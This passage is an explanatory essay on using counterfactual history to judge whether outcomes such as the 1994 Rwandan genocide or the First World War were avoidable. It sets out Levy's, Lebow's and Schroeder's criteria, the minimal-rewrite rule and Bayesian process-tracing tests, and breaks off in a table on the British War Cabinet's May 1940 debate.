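# Counterfactual history as a test of whether an outcome was still avoidable

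## What it means to say an outcome could still have been avoided

Counterfactual history is reasoning about what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. Historians and political scientists change one thing in the record, such as a decision or the result of a battle, and argue about what would have followed. They do this to work out what caused a war, a revolution or a massacre, and to judge whether anyone could have prevented it. The same reasoning can in principle be applied to disasters that have not happened, such as the catastrophes some researchers fear from artificial intelligence, where the practical question is which decisions are still open.

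### A dispute about Rwanda

On 6 April 1994, unidentified attackers shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Within hours, extremists from the Hutu majority began killing moderate Hutu and members of the Tutsi minority. Three months later, between 500,000 and 800,000 people were dead, most of them Tutsi. The United Nations had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country when the killing began, and their commander, Roméo Dallaire, said that with troops and the right mandate he could have prevented most of the killing.

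A panel of senior officers examined Dallaire's claim for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict. Drawing on their discussions, Feil (1998) concluded in *Preventing Genocide* that a modern force of 5,000, sent between 7 and 21 April, could have significantly altered the outcome. The force would have seized key points across the country at once and kept the violence in the capital from spreading to the countryside. The political scientist Alan Kuperman disagreed, arguing in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* that an intervention ordered as soon as Western leaders knew of a nationwide genocide would have come too late to save more than a quarter of the 500,000 Tutsi who died.

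Des Forges (2000), in *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda*, answered Kuperman by defending a different plan. She argued that the peacekeepers already in Rwanda, together with some 1,000 French and Belgian soldiers who flew in to rescue foreigners, could have deterred the killers by acting promptly. Kuperman replied that Hutu forces in the capital outnumbered the rescue troops five to one. More recently, Tripodi (2025), in *Rwanda 1994*, argued that the peacekeepers could have stopped the genocide despite their small numbers and poor equipment, but that their senior leaders lacked the determination and competence to use force from 7 April.

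These writers broadly agree on what happened but disagree about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, sets out the parts of a counterfactual. The antecedent is the supposed change to history, the consequent is the result said to follow, and the connecting principles are the assumptions that link the two. The four positions on Rwanda start from different antecedents.

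| | Antecedent | Consequent | Main connecting principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feil | 5,000 troops arrive between 7 and 21 April | The killing does not spread to the countryside | Extremists give way to a force that holds key points everywhere |
| Kuperman | Washington orders a full intervention about 20 April | At most 125,000 of the 500,000 victims live | The airlift takes weeks, and half the victims die within three |
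| Des Forges | Troops already present act in the first days, and foreign governments condemn the organisers | The killers hold back | The organisers respond to resistance and censure |
| Tripodi | The peacekeepers use force from 7 April | The genocide slows or stops | An early military response sends the killers a strong message |

Some of the dispute between Des Forges and Kuperman is about facts, which matter because they affect how many people an intervention could have saved. Des Forges accused Kuperman of exaggerating the speed of the slaughter. A slower genocide would have left more people for late troops to save. Kuperman pointed out that her own book had hundreds of thousands of Tutsi dead within two weeks, so they disagreed less about speed than her letter suggests. What a small force could have done in the first days is harder to settle. Des Forges cites Belgian military records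 of soldiers who deterred killings when their orders let them use their weapons. These records are evidence of what soldiers could do in particular places, but much weaker evidence of what a small force could have done across Rwanda.

A claim that an outcome was avoidable also needs a date, because someone can hold that it was preventable in January and mostly beyond prevention in April. Kuperman's pessimism is about late April. He wrote that a lack of will had led the United States and Britain to block a stronger peacekeeping force before the genocide began, and he thought early diplomacy was the best hope of averting such killing.

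### Improbable, accidental or avoidable

"It need not have happened" can mean that the outcome was improbable, that it depended on accident, or that some actor could have prevented it. Only the third meaning is avoidability, which neither implies nor follows from either of the other two.

An outcome is improbable if a well-informed observer would have given it a low probability beforehand. A great earthquake in a given city in a given year is improbable, but nobody can prevent it. Mass killing in Rwanda, by contrast, was very likely by the second day but still preventable, if Feil is right. Estimates of such probabilities made after the event are subject to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to give it a higher prior probability than they would have in advance. This bias makes the past look more determined than the future, as Levy notes, and so can hide alternatives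 that were open at the time.

An outcome depended on accident if a slightly different start would have led to a different result. Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, defines contingency as this sensitivity to initial conditions and distinguishes it from chance. Even a fully deterministic world could contain such outcomes. According to *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science*, an outcome was inevitable if all or most of the paths history could have taken lead to it. The historian Geoffrey Parker has argued that Spain could easily have won without some unexpected shifts in the wind, so the defeat of the Spanish Armada may have depended on accident, though no admiral could have controlled the wind. The word "contingency" can be confusing because scholars use it for both chance and free human choice, as the quotations in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*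 illustrate.

Avoidability needs an actor and an action. Write O for the outcome, t for a time and a for an action. Then O is avoidable at time t if some actor could at that time have taken an action a for which

P(O | do(a)) is substantially lower than P(O).

P(O) is the probability, assessed at time t, that the outcome occurs if the course at that time continues, and P(O | do(a)) is its probability if someone carries out action a. A decision point is a period in which a named actor can still take such an action. How large a drop in probability counts as substantial depends on the stakes, and the analyst has to choose a threshold and defend it.

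The definition also requires a specific choice of O. Kuperman estimates that a full intervention would have saved at most 125,000 of 500,000 people, so at least 375,000 would have died anyway. If O is "more than 400,000 Tutsi die", then in his best case O was still avoidable in late April, but if O is "more than 300,000 Tutsi die", a full intervention could no longer have prevented it. People debating whether "the genocide" was preventable can switch between these two outcomes without noticing.

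P(O | X) is the probability of O on learning that X happened, while P(O | do(X)) is the probability of O if someone brings X about. Suppose a town has 100 house fires in a year. The dispatcher sends one engine to each of the 80 small fires, and 8 of those houses burn down. The dispatcher sends three engines to each of the 20 large fires, and 10 of those houses burn down. Overall, 18% of the houses are lost. A neighbour who sees three engines in the street should raise their estimate of the chance that the house will be lost to 50%, because three engines are a sign of a large fire. Now suppose the town decides to send three engines to every fire, and this cuts the losses among the small fires from 8 to 2. Sending three engines then reduces total losses from 18% to 12%, even though seeing three engines is evidence that a house is more likely to be lost.

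Avoidability concerns the second kind of probability, and the historical record mostly supplies the first. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that a researcher who cannot run an experiment can test a claim about the cause of an event in two ways, either by imagining what would have happened without the supposed cause or by looking for real cases in which it was absent. Fearon shows that comparing real cases also depends on a counterfactual. The comparison is unbiased only if the other influences on the outcome would not have differed systematically had the supposed cause taken different values in those cases. That condition fails in the town, because the dispatcher chooses the number of engines according to the size of the fire. It may also fail when researchers compare countries that received foreign troops with countries that did not.

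### Which changes count, and what removing a cause does

The requirement that some actor could have taken the action rules out many interesting counterfactuals. Levy distinguishes between plausible-world and miracle counterfactuals. Plausible-world counterfactuals start from an event one can easily imagine having happened, such as a failed assassination. Miracle counterfactuals, such as Napoleon having missiles, put no limit on the change and do not explain how the altered world came about. They cannot show that an outcome was avoidable, because nobody at the time could have made the change. A theorist can still use them to trace what a theory implies under conditions that never occurred, and a moralist can swap the identities of two countries to see whether the verdict changes.

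Philosophers use "miracle" in a slightly different sense, to mean a small break in the causal laws. In *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, Reiss contrasts the philosopher David Lewis, who would use such a break to insert the antecedent and leave its background unchanged, with historians, who ask what would have made the antecedent likely. Reiss's example is a study by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong of the 1938 Munich crisis, in which Britain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Khong asks whether Anthony Eden, Duff Cooper or Winston Churchill could have been prime minister instead of Neville Chamberlain, rather than simply supposing that Chamberlain stood firm. The expression do(a) works like Lewis's miracle because it sets the action without specifying why anyone would take it. The definition of avoidability therefore has to require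 separately that the action was available, and only historical evidence can establish that.

Whether removing a cause would have prevented an outcome depends on whether the cause was necessary or sufficient. An outcome cannot occur without a necessary cause, so an actor who could have removed one could have prevented the outcome. A sufficient cause produces the outcome whenever it is present, but removing it may not prevent the outcome, since another sufficient cause may still produce it. Levy adds that removing one sufficient cause still closes a path to the outcome and presumably lowers its probability. If several other paths stay open, the drop may be too small to matter.

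If the First World War required the assassination of the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, better protection for him would have prevented it. But if any of several events could have set off the war, saving him might only have delayed it. A necessary cause also isn't always the most important one. Levy compares the last link in a causal chain to a dropped pass near the end of a football game, which loses the game only because of everything that happened before it.

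### Whether counterfactuals belong in history

The modern method goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In a 1905 essay, he proposed that historians imagine changing one or a few of the actual causes, then use general knowledge of how people behave to judge whether the same effect "would be expected". He acknowledged that the procedure was odd, since to find the real causal connections, "we construct unreal ones".

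Many historians rejected counterfactual history. The British philosopher Michael Oakeshott, writing in 1933, called it "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history". E. H. Carr, in *What Is History?*, dismissed it as a parlour game. Levy breaks Carr's complaint down into the charges that writers choose the turning point arbitrarily, speculate about what came next, and arrange both to suit the conclusion they already favour. Niall Ferguson, who edited the collection *Virtual History* in the 1990s, defended the practice on the grounds that people in the past chose between futures they could imagine, most of which never happened, and that a historian who ignores those futures cannot explain the choices.

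Oakeshott's ban on counterfactuals is very hard to keep. Historians who write that one thing caused another usually imply that the second would probably have been different without the first, and Carr himself described history as a study of causes. Carr's suspicion of self-serving counterfactuals has held up better. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that war in 1914 would almost certainly not have occurred without the assassination. The historian Paul Schroeder answers that avoiding it would have taken too many changes, each too difficult. Levy observes that scholars who stress accident and scholars who stress deep structural forces often draw opposite conclusions from the same case, much as Carr warned.

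Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin tried to discipline the practice in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). They proposed six rules, which Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, goes through one by one:

1. Clarity: state exactly what changes and what result is supposed to follow.
2. Cotenability: spell out the connecting principles, and make sure that they and the antecedent can all be true together.
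3. The minimal-rewrite rule: choose an antecedent that alters as few well-established historical facts as possible.
4. Theoretical consistency: use connecting principles that agree with well-established theory.
5. Statistical consistency: use connecting principles that agree with well-established statistical patterns.
6. Projectability: draw testable implications from the connecting principles and check them against other real cases.

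Later scholars have mostly kept these rules and added to them. Levy treats the statistical and projectability rules as parts of the theoretical one. Levy also asks analysts to keep the time between antecedent and consequent short, compare rival counterfactuals, and look for redirecting counterfactuals, which are later events or responses that return the altered history to its original outcome.

The weak point is the lack of agreed theory. Tetlock and Belkin themselves found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals, and Levy concedes that international relations has few well-established laws. Virmajoki doubts that testing predictions will reduce the number of schools, because historical processes are slow and a prediction may fail because of an auxiliary assumption. He would rather map the range of alternative histories that the competing theories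 allow. This is a workable fallback for judging avoidability, because the case that an outcome was avoidable is stronger if an action lowers its probability under several rival theories than if it does so under only one.

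## Choosing the change: the minimal-rewrite rule

A test of avoidability begins with the choice of an antecedent, the change to history that the analyst imagines. Under the minimal-rewrite rule, the analyst picks one that alters as few well-established facts as possible. This serves the same purpose as a control group in an experiment. If two histories differ in only one respect, any difference in how they end must come from it, and each further change makes it harder to tell which one mattered.

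Suppose a historian wants to know how much Ronald Reagan contributed to the end of the Cold War, and so has to imagine the late 1980s with a different president. *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) compares two ways of removing him. The bullet that John Hinckley fired at Reagan in 1981 could have lodged a few millimetres closer to a vital organ, or Reagan could have lost the 1980 election. Lebow prefers the bullet because its path could have shifted without changing anything else that affected relations with Moscow. For Reagan to lose the election, the economy, the voters or his opponent would have had to be different, and any of those differences might have affected those relations by itself.

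Levy notes that analysts often choose assassinations, deaths in office and close elections because these replace a leader but leave institutions and public attitudes as they were. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used this idea in a statistical study comparing successful and failed assassination attempts. Whether someone tries to kill a leader may depend on the state of the country, but whether the attempt succeeds is largely luck. Levy reports that they found successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and of institutional change, while failed ones did not.

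The rule limits the size of the antecedent, but the consequent can be any size, because that is what the analyst is trying to find out. In 1572 the duke of Alba, whose army was besieging the Dutch town of Haarlem, fell ill. His son took command, rejected the town's offer to surrender on terms and so prolonged the Dutch revolt. In Lebow's account, King Philip II of Spain then convinced himself that the Dutch held out only because of English support, and decided to deal with England directly. Keeping Alba healthy is a tiny change, but it might have altered relations among the three countries for decades. It is also useful to find that a different leader would have made little difference, because historians then learn that the leader mattered less than they thought.

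A small change can still be a poor antecedent. Blaise Pascal wrote that the face of the earth would have changed if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter. Lebow accepts that the change is trivial but calls it arbitrary, because nothing in the situation would have made Cleopatra look different. A good antecedent arises from the circumstances through a mechanism that the analyst can name.

### Probability and wording

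Levy's corollary to the rule is that an antecedent is better the more probable it was beforehand and the less probable the actual event was. The best antecedents are therefore events that a well-informed observer would have expected instead of what happened. For instance, the Persians heavily outnumbered the Greeks at the battle of Salamis in 480 BCE, so a Persian victory there is a small rewrite.

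The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo fits the corollary well. One conspirator failed to kill him on his way to the city hall. Another, Gavrilo Princip, was lamenting the failure when the procession took a wrong turn and had to back up, leaving the archduke's car stopped in front of him. Princip fired twice at point-blank range. Levy judges that the plot was more likely to fail than succeed.

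"The assassination fails" is still too vague, however. Levy lists four ways in which Franz Ferdinand could have survived:

- Princip fires and misses.
- Princip misses the archduke but kills his wife, Sophie.
- An earlier bomb explodes, and Princip never fires.
- Nobody attempts an assassination.

Franz Ferdinand could have survived his visit to Sarajevo in several ways, and each leaves Austria-Hungary in a different position. If nobody tries to kill him, Austria-Hungary has no new grievance against Serbia. If the bomb explodes or Princip misses, it has to respond to an attack on the heir to the throne, but the heir is unharmed. If only his wife, Sophie, dies, it has to respond to a murder, and the bereaved heir will want a say in how. The likelihood of war could differ in each case, so two historians who both suppose that "the assassination fails" may be arguing about different histories.

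Adding detail to an antecedent makes it less probable, because a specific antecedent is only one of the ways in which a general one could come true. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer in June 1914 gave the plot a 20% chance of success and thought the four kinds of failure equally likely. Failure in general then had a probability of 80%, four times that of success. But each kind of failure had a probability of only 20%, no higher than that of the assassination itself. An analyst who supposes only that the plot fails avoids this problem but gets a less precise answer, because the resulting chance of war is an average over four different situations.

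Levy recommends moderate detail. One way to apply his advice is to specify only the details that would have changed how other people responded, such as whether Sophie died.

### Which decisions could easily have gone differently

When the antecedent is a decision, scholars disagree about which alternatives were close enough to the real one. Ferguson would admit only alternatives that people at the time considered and put on record. This keeps historians from crediting leaders with ideas available only in hindsight. But as Levy points out, people don't write everything down, and some records disappear. Lebow objects that the restriction favours elites in political systems where leaders feel safe recording their thoughts. It also excludes accidents, impulses and acts of nature, including Hinckley's bullet and Alba's illness. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*,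 doubts that contemporaries are good judges of what is possible. At the end of the nineteenth century, few people thought a fundamental change in physics was plausible, but one soon followed.

Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, describe a stricter version. They study critical junctures, short periods in which actors' choices have unusually large and lasting effects. One way to apply the rule, they suggest, is to consider only policies that were "available, considered, and narrowly defeated". A narrow defeat is good evidence that the decision could have gone the other way. They also cite the social scientist James Mahoney, who looks for an available option that the actors should have adopted according to theory. The choice they made is then the anomaly, much as the successful assassination is in Levy's corollary. Levy treats closeness as a matter of degree,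 so the nearer leaders came to choosing differently, the smaller the rewrite.

The historian Paul Schroeder thinks Ferguson's restriction goes too far. In his chapter of *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, edited by Goertz and Levy (2005), he argues that historians should ask what else the actors could have done under the existing circumstances, including alternatives that contemporaries failed to see or take seriously. A test of avoidability needs this wider search, because a step that nobody thought of might have prevented a disaster.

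Levy accepts a counterfactual in which leaders take an option they neglected, but only if the analyst explains why they neglected it. If a message went astray in a system that normally worked, or an erratic leader ignored the option for no clear reason, then supposing that the leader took it is a small change. The change is not small if leaders passed over the option because they thought they lacked the resources, expected the drawbacks to outweigh the benefits, or feared a backlash at home, since the analyst would also have to alter whatever gave them those reasons.

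These tests can give different results for the same antecedent. In *The Pity of War*, Ferguson suggests that a more militaristic Germany might have averted the First World War. He is referring to a 1913 plan, favoured by the officer Erich Ludendorff, to add 300,000 men to the army. Lebow replies that this antecedent breaks Ferguson's own rule, since the German chancellor never seriously considered the plan and Ferguson calls the spending politically impossible. The table compares the plan with a stronger peacekeeping force for Rwanda, which the United States and Britain blocked before the genocide.

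| Test | Germany adopts Ludendorff's plan in 1913 | Rwanda gets a stronger peacekeeping force before April 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson: contemporaries considered it and left a record | Disputable, since an army officer proposed it but the chancellor ignored it | Passes |
| Capoccia and Kelemen: available, considered and narrowly defeated | Fails | Depends on how close the decision was |
| Schroeder: the actors could have done it, whether or not they saw it | Worth examining if Germany could have raised the money | Passes |
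| Levy: an accident explains why they did not do it | Fails | Fails if lack of will explains the refusal |

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, offers a more formal version of Levy's test. Suppose state A is deciding whether to seize a province from state B. A gets 1 if it seizes the province and B gives way, −2 if B fights, and 0 if it leaves the province alone. B would rather fight than give way. A foresees this and leaves the province alone. These plans form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning each actor's plan is its best response to the other's at every point in the game, including points the players never reach. Seizing the province is "off the equilibrium path" because A doesn't do it in this equilibrium.

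Levy holds that such a choice is not a small change. A historian who supposes that A seized the province has to say why. A may have misjudged B, or B may have become too weak to fight. If B was weaker, the altered history differs from the real one in B's strength as well as A's choice, and B's weakness might have had other effects.

Some games have several equilibria, and Levy accepts a switch between them as a small change. Capoccia and Kelemen quote an example from the economist Brian Arthur, in which cars arrive on an island that has no rule about which side to drive on. Either side is stable once everyone drives on it, because no driver gains by switching alone. A historian can therefore imagine the drivers settling on the other side of the road without giving them different motives.

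Levy's test and the game-theoretic version are better suited to explaining events than to judging whether they were avoidable, because leaders could have taken an option even if they rejected it because they thought its drawbacks too great. The US and British governments had reasons to refuse a stronger force for Rwanda, so agreeing to one would have been a large departure from how they were behaving. But if they could have agreed, and if the force would have made the genocide substantially less likely, then the genocide was avoidable. Only some of Levy's reasons for neglect mean that a state could not have acted. A real lack of resources does, but a mistaken belief that it lacked them, or its leaders' fear of the voters, does not.

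### Changes that bring others with them

Changes to political systems, economies, cultures or the balance of power usually fail the rule. Levy's example is the claim that there would have been no Cold War if the Soviet Union had been democratic. Such institutions develop slowly, so whatever might have produced a democratic Soviet Union by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could credit the absence of a Cold War to democracy.

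Zhao, in *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, gives a philosophical account of why such cases fail. She calls a causal system modular if each cause in it has only one effect. In a modular system, an investigator can change one thing, see what else changes, and infer what causes what. Sceptics about counterfactual history think the past is too interconnected for this. Zhao answers that some parts of the past are less interconnected than others, and that the minimal-rewrite rule steers historians towards them.

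Zhao bases her argument on outcomes that a long series of earlier events made likely while closing off the alternatives. The huge size of sauropod dinosaurs, for example, followed from their body shape, egg-laying habits and pressure from predators, among other things. Nobody could remove the size from the story without disturbing all of these. When a change would require rewriting much of the past, Zhao infers that the outcome probably has many causal connections to its surroundings. Historians who avoid such changes also avoid the systems in which they cannot vary one thing at a time. She offers this as a hypothesis to check case by case.

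Zhao also admits that the rule is ambiguous about which facts should change as little as possible. In *Darwin Deleted*, the historian Peter Bowler imagines a nineteenth century without Charles Darwin, in which natural selection plays a smaller part in theories of evolution. His critic Robert Richards replies that another naturalist, such as Alfred Russel Wallace, would probably have developed a very similar theory. Bowler's story needs a larger change than removing one man, because it also requires that nobody else take Darwin's place.

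Zhao's argument has two gaps. An outcome may be hard to change because several independent causes would each have produced it, and independent causes are easy to vary one at a time. And an antecedent that requires little rewriting of earlier history can still have countless effects afterwards. Schroeder gives an example from France's war against a coalition from 1798 to 1801. Napoleon could easily have died in that war, and he nearly lost the battle of Marengo in June 1800. Schroeder argues that no amount of research could establish what would have followed from his death. Defeat at Marengo would not have changed the main result of the war or ended Napoleon's rule. Both changes are easy to imagine, but a historian can trace the consequences only of the defeat.

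Virmajoki thinks historians worry too much about how the antecedent came about, and that they can stipulate it as a surgical intervention, meaning a change to one thing that has no separate effect on anything else relevant. For example, in 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington observed the sun's gravity bending starlight by the amount Einstein had predicted. To ask what would have happened without the observation, a historian can suppose that clouds hid the stars. Virmajoki warns that historians who search for the most plausible route to an antecedent can end up changing the question. A historian who sets out to study the effects of Soviet democracy, for instance, may instead study the effects of whatever could have brought it about.

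The minimal-rewrite rule is good advice for finding out whether one thing caused another. It helps less with judging avoidability, which also requires that somebody could have made the change. The rule simplifies only the start of the altered history. Virmajoki concedes that antecedents commonly have many effects, which have further effects, and that tracing them is extremely difficult.

Trying to find a small change can be instructive even when it fails. Levy's example is whether the United States would have entered the First World War if Germany had not used submarine warfare. To decide whether removing submarine warfare is a small change, the historian has to work out why Germany used it, which means studying German aims, politics and appetite for risk.

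### Lebow's looser criteria

Lebow follows the minimal-rewrite rule where he can, but he considers many of the published criteria for counterfactuals too restrictive. Fearon, for instance, would allow only changes that are close in time and space to the hypothesized outcome and seem likely to produce it and little else. Lebow objects that almost every change has several consequences, and that analysts who understood events completely enough to identify the exceptions would no longer need counterfactuals.

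Other scholars want antecedents that follow from good theory. Lebow answers that most theories of international relations concern the character of states or the distribution of power between them, and no small change could alter either. The most believable small changes, such as illnesses, accidents and undelivered messages, lie outside any theory of politics. This creates a tension in Tetlock and Belkin's list, because an analyst who starts from theory will often need a large antecedent.

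Lebow proposes eight criteria of his own, some of them adapted from Tetlock and Belkin:

1. Clarity: follow Tetlock and Belkin's rule, and also state the conditions that the antecedent itself would need.
2. Cotenability: follow Tetlock and Belkin's rule.
3. Enabling changes: name any further changes that the antecedent requires, and check that they do not undercut it.
4. Historical consistency: follow the minimal-rewrite rule where possible, but pay more attention to the nature of the changes than to their number.
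5. Theoretical consistency: name the theories, findings and assumptions behind the argument.
6. Compound probability: remember that every added step makes a specific result less likely, and say how specific the claimed result is.
7. Interconnectedness: say what else the antecedent would change, and how those changes might affect the consequent.
8. Redirecting counterfactuals: look for them, as Levy also advises.

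The requirement to state what the antecedent needs rules out some changes that look modest at first. Some historians have argued that timely public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death. Lebow points out that communities would have had to know that human action could affect the spread of disease, and would have needed the authority and the will to restrict travel and trade against the wishes of the wealthy. None of this was realistic at the time, and large-scale quarantines against plague came only in the eighteenth century. By this reasoning, a high death toll was unavoidable in 1348, even though the measures needed no advanced technology.

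The fourth criterion is Lebow's main departure from a strict reading of the rule. He argues that several small, realistic changes can be more plausible than one unrealistic change, especially if they lead more directly to the consequent. For example, three independent changes with a probability of 80% each have a joint probability of about 51%, compared with 10% for a single unlikely change. But "realistic" is a matter of judgement, and an analyst who is free to add changes can reach almost any result, as Carr feared. Lebow thinks his criteria can weed out poor counterfactuals but cannot prove a good one.

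In his sixth criterion, Lebow asks researchers to say whether they are predicting one specific alternative world, a set of worlds that share some feature, or any world other than the real one. This makes avoidability easier to study, because a claim that a war was avoidable is of the broadest kind. A researcher who makes that claim has to show that peace would have been substantially more likely, but does not have to describe the peace.

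### Starting from the outcome that did not happen

Schroeder concludes from cases like Napoleon's that a major change alters too much for historians to calculate what follows, while a minor one alters too little to explain anything important. Levy thinks Schroeder underestimates how much can depend on small events, and cites the Sarajevo assassination and the American presidential election of 2000. Schroeder's examples show only that some small changes are useless.

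Schroeder proposes reversing the usual method, which starts with a small change and asks whether the outcome would have been different. He starts with the different outcome and asks what it would have required. He applies this to the First World War, which ended the longest period without war between the great powers in European history. He assumes that such a long peace had causes, so the historian must identify the conditions and actions that kept it, find out which were missing in 1914, and ask whether anyone could have supplied them. Schroeder concludes that the war had become unavoidable by 1914. Levy, who disagrees with him about small changes, calls the reversed test an equally valid form of counterfactual analysis.

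The reversed test also involves timing. Schroeder imagines someone driving an old car with faulty brakes and steering down a steep mountain road that has no guard rails. The trip need not end in a crash, but if the driver fails to take the necessary precautions, at some point a crash becomes inevitable. He suggests that historians who call an event inevitable often mean only that the time for avoiding it has passed. This is close to the idea of a decision point, since both depend on when effective action was last possible.

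The usual method can show that an outcome was avoidable by finding one available action that would have made it substantially less likely. It gives much weaker evidence that an outcome was unavoidable, because if one action would have failed, another might have worked, and nobody can try them all. The reversed test is better for showing that an outcome was unavoidable, because the historian works out what any successful action would have had to achieve. It also suits outcomes, such as the breakdown of a long peace, that may happen mainly because people stopped doing what had prevented them.

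Testing one change at a time can mislead an analyst when an outcome has several sufficient causes. Suppose a ship has three leaks, each large enough to sink it. An analyst who imagines repairing only one leak at a time will find that the ship sinks in every case, and may conclude that nobody could have saved it. Asking what the ship needed to stay afloat shows that it needed all three repairs. The loss was easily avoidable if one owner could have made them during a single stay in dock, but much harder to avoid if they depended on three people who did not trust one another. The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of avoidability unless the analyst also considers how many people had to make them and whether one decision could have brought about several. Otherwise, a historian could make an event look inevitable by dividing one required change into many smaller ones.

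Schroeder's argument depends on what counts as an available action. He writes that the steps that would have preserved peace in 1914 were objectively feasible but had become "subjectively unthinkable", so he counts the war as unavoidable. Analysts who always treat unthinkable actions as unavailable can never find that leaders missed a chance because they were too narrow-minded to see it, while those who never do so must call almost every war avoidable, since governments can always decline to fight. A workable middle course is to ask whether anyone at the time proposed the action to a person who had the power to take it. Such a proposal shows that someone could think of the action, though not that it would have worked.

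## Finding evidence that the alternative was open, and until when

Leaders turn down many proposals they never intended to accept, so a recorded proposal is only weak evidence that they might have acted differently. To find out how close they came to doing so, researchers use process tracing, which tests a causal explanation of one case against evidence about each step. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, puts careful description first. A researcher cannot explain how a decision developed without knowing what the people involved knew and wanted at a series of specific moments.

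For the question of whether an option was open, the procedure has four steps:

1. State the rival hypotheses. One is that the option was live, meaning that the people in charge could well have chosen it. The other is that they were never going to take it.
2. List the evidence to expect if each hypothesis is true.
3. Search for all of it, including whatever would count against the hypothesis the researcher prefers.
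4. Update the probability of each hypothesis in light of what the search found and what it failed to find.

Listing the expected evidence takes the most thought, because evidence helps only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. If a prime minister declares in public that the country will never negotiate, a historian can learn little from the speech about whether the prime minister was determined to fight or quietly looking for terms, because prime ministers make such speeches in both cases.

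An outcome was avoidable only if an alternative was available. The fact that an option was live is strong evidence that it was available, though an option can be available without being live.

The British War Cabinet's debate of 26 to 28 May 1940 is a good example. Germany had attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May, the day Winston Churchill became prime minister. By 26 May France was close to defeat and the British army was retreating to the port of Dunkirk. The War Cabinet, made up of five senior ministers, had to decide whether to join France in approaching Benito Mussolini, the dictator of still-neutral Italy. Some of the ministers hoped he could find out what peace terms Hitler would accept.

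### The four tests

Collier describes four tests, which he adapts from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Stephen Van Evera. He classifies them by whether passing is necessary or sufficient for accepting a hypothesis. They can also be defined by how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis:

- In a straw-in-the-wind test, the evidence is only somewhat more probable if the option was live.
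- In a hoop test, the evidence is almost certain to turn up if the option was live, but may well turn up anyway. Failing to find it does great damage to the hypothesis, while finding it helps only a little.
- In a smoking-gun test, the evidence is very improbable unless the option was live. Finding it is strong support, but it may not turn up even if the hypothesis is true.
- In a doubly decisive test, the evidence is almost certain if the option was live and very improbable if it was not.

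Collier illustrates the weakest test with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a guard dog stays silent on the night a racehorse disappears. This suggests that the dog knew the intruder, but a dog may stay quiet for other reasons.

Bayes' rule gives the size of each update. Write L for the hypothesis that the option was live, N for the hypothesis that it was not, and E for the evidence. Then

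P(L | E) = P(E | L) × P(L) ÷ [P(E | L) × P(L) + P(E | N) × P(N)].

P(L) is the prior, the probability of L before the search. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a historian starts with a prior of 0.30 that the approach to Mussolini was live, then looks for a private note in which a minister with no strong commitment to either side supports it. The historian thinks such a note would turn up with probability 0.60 if the approach was live and 0.05 if it was not. In 1,000 such cases, the approach would be live in 300, and the note would turn up in 180 of those and in 35 of the other 700. If the historian finds the note, the probability that the approach was live is therefore 180 out of 215, or about 0.84.

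Now suppose the historian starts again from 0.30 and checks whether any minister proposed the approach in Cabinet. The probability of finding a proposal is 0.95 if the approach was live and 0.50 if it was not, because ministers also propose ideas that have no chance. In 1,000 such cases, the search would find nothing in 15 of the 300 where the approach was live and in 350 of the 700 where it was not. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the approach was live therefore drops to 15 out of 365, or 0.04.

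The table repeats the calculation for all four tests, always from a prior of 0.30.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if live | Chance if not live | Probability of "live" if found | Probability of "live" if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Smoking-gun | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

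In Collier's scheme, failing a hoop test eliminates a hypothesis and passing a smoking-gun test confirms it. Using probabilities makes both results matters of degree, which fits Collier's warning that the categories are not rigid. The same document may be a straw in the wind for one researcher and a smoking gun for another, depending on what each already knows and assumes. Mahoney adds that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests when there is real doubt about them.

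Together, five of the straws in the table would still raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.64, provided they are independent. Three historians who quote the same page of minutes are not independent sources, so they count as one piece of evidence.

### What the War Cabinet considered

Paul Reynaud, the French prime minister, came to London on 26 May hoping that concessions would keep Italy out of the war. In *Cabinet's Finest Hour*, Owen quotes the minutes listing what Italy would probably want, including neutral status for Gibraltar and the Suez Canal, a demilitarised Malta and limits on navies in the Mediterranean.

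Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, was thinking of a wider peace. The evening before, he had told the Italian ambassador that Britain would consider any proposal for peace in Europe that protected its liberty and independence. Christopher Hill, in *To Continue Alone?*, shows how the discussion of buying off Italy kept turning into one about a general settlement with Hitler. Historians still disagree about exactly what divided the ministers, as Schwarz (2000) points out in *Hinge of Fate*, a review of John Lukacs's book on the crisis. It helps to distinguish the option of approaching Mussolini at once from that of considering peace terms later.

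The next table gives the five ministers' positions, based on Hill and on the extracts from the minutes in the Museum of the Prime Minister's *The Cabinet Crisis, May 1940*.

| | 26 May | 27 May | 28 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halifax | Would consider proposals that left Britain independent | Would accept such terms to avoid disaster | Still wants to try mediation, but expects little from it |
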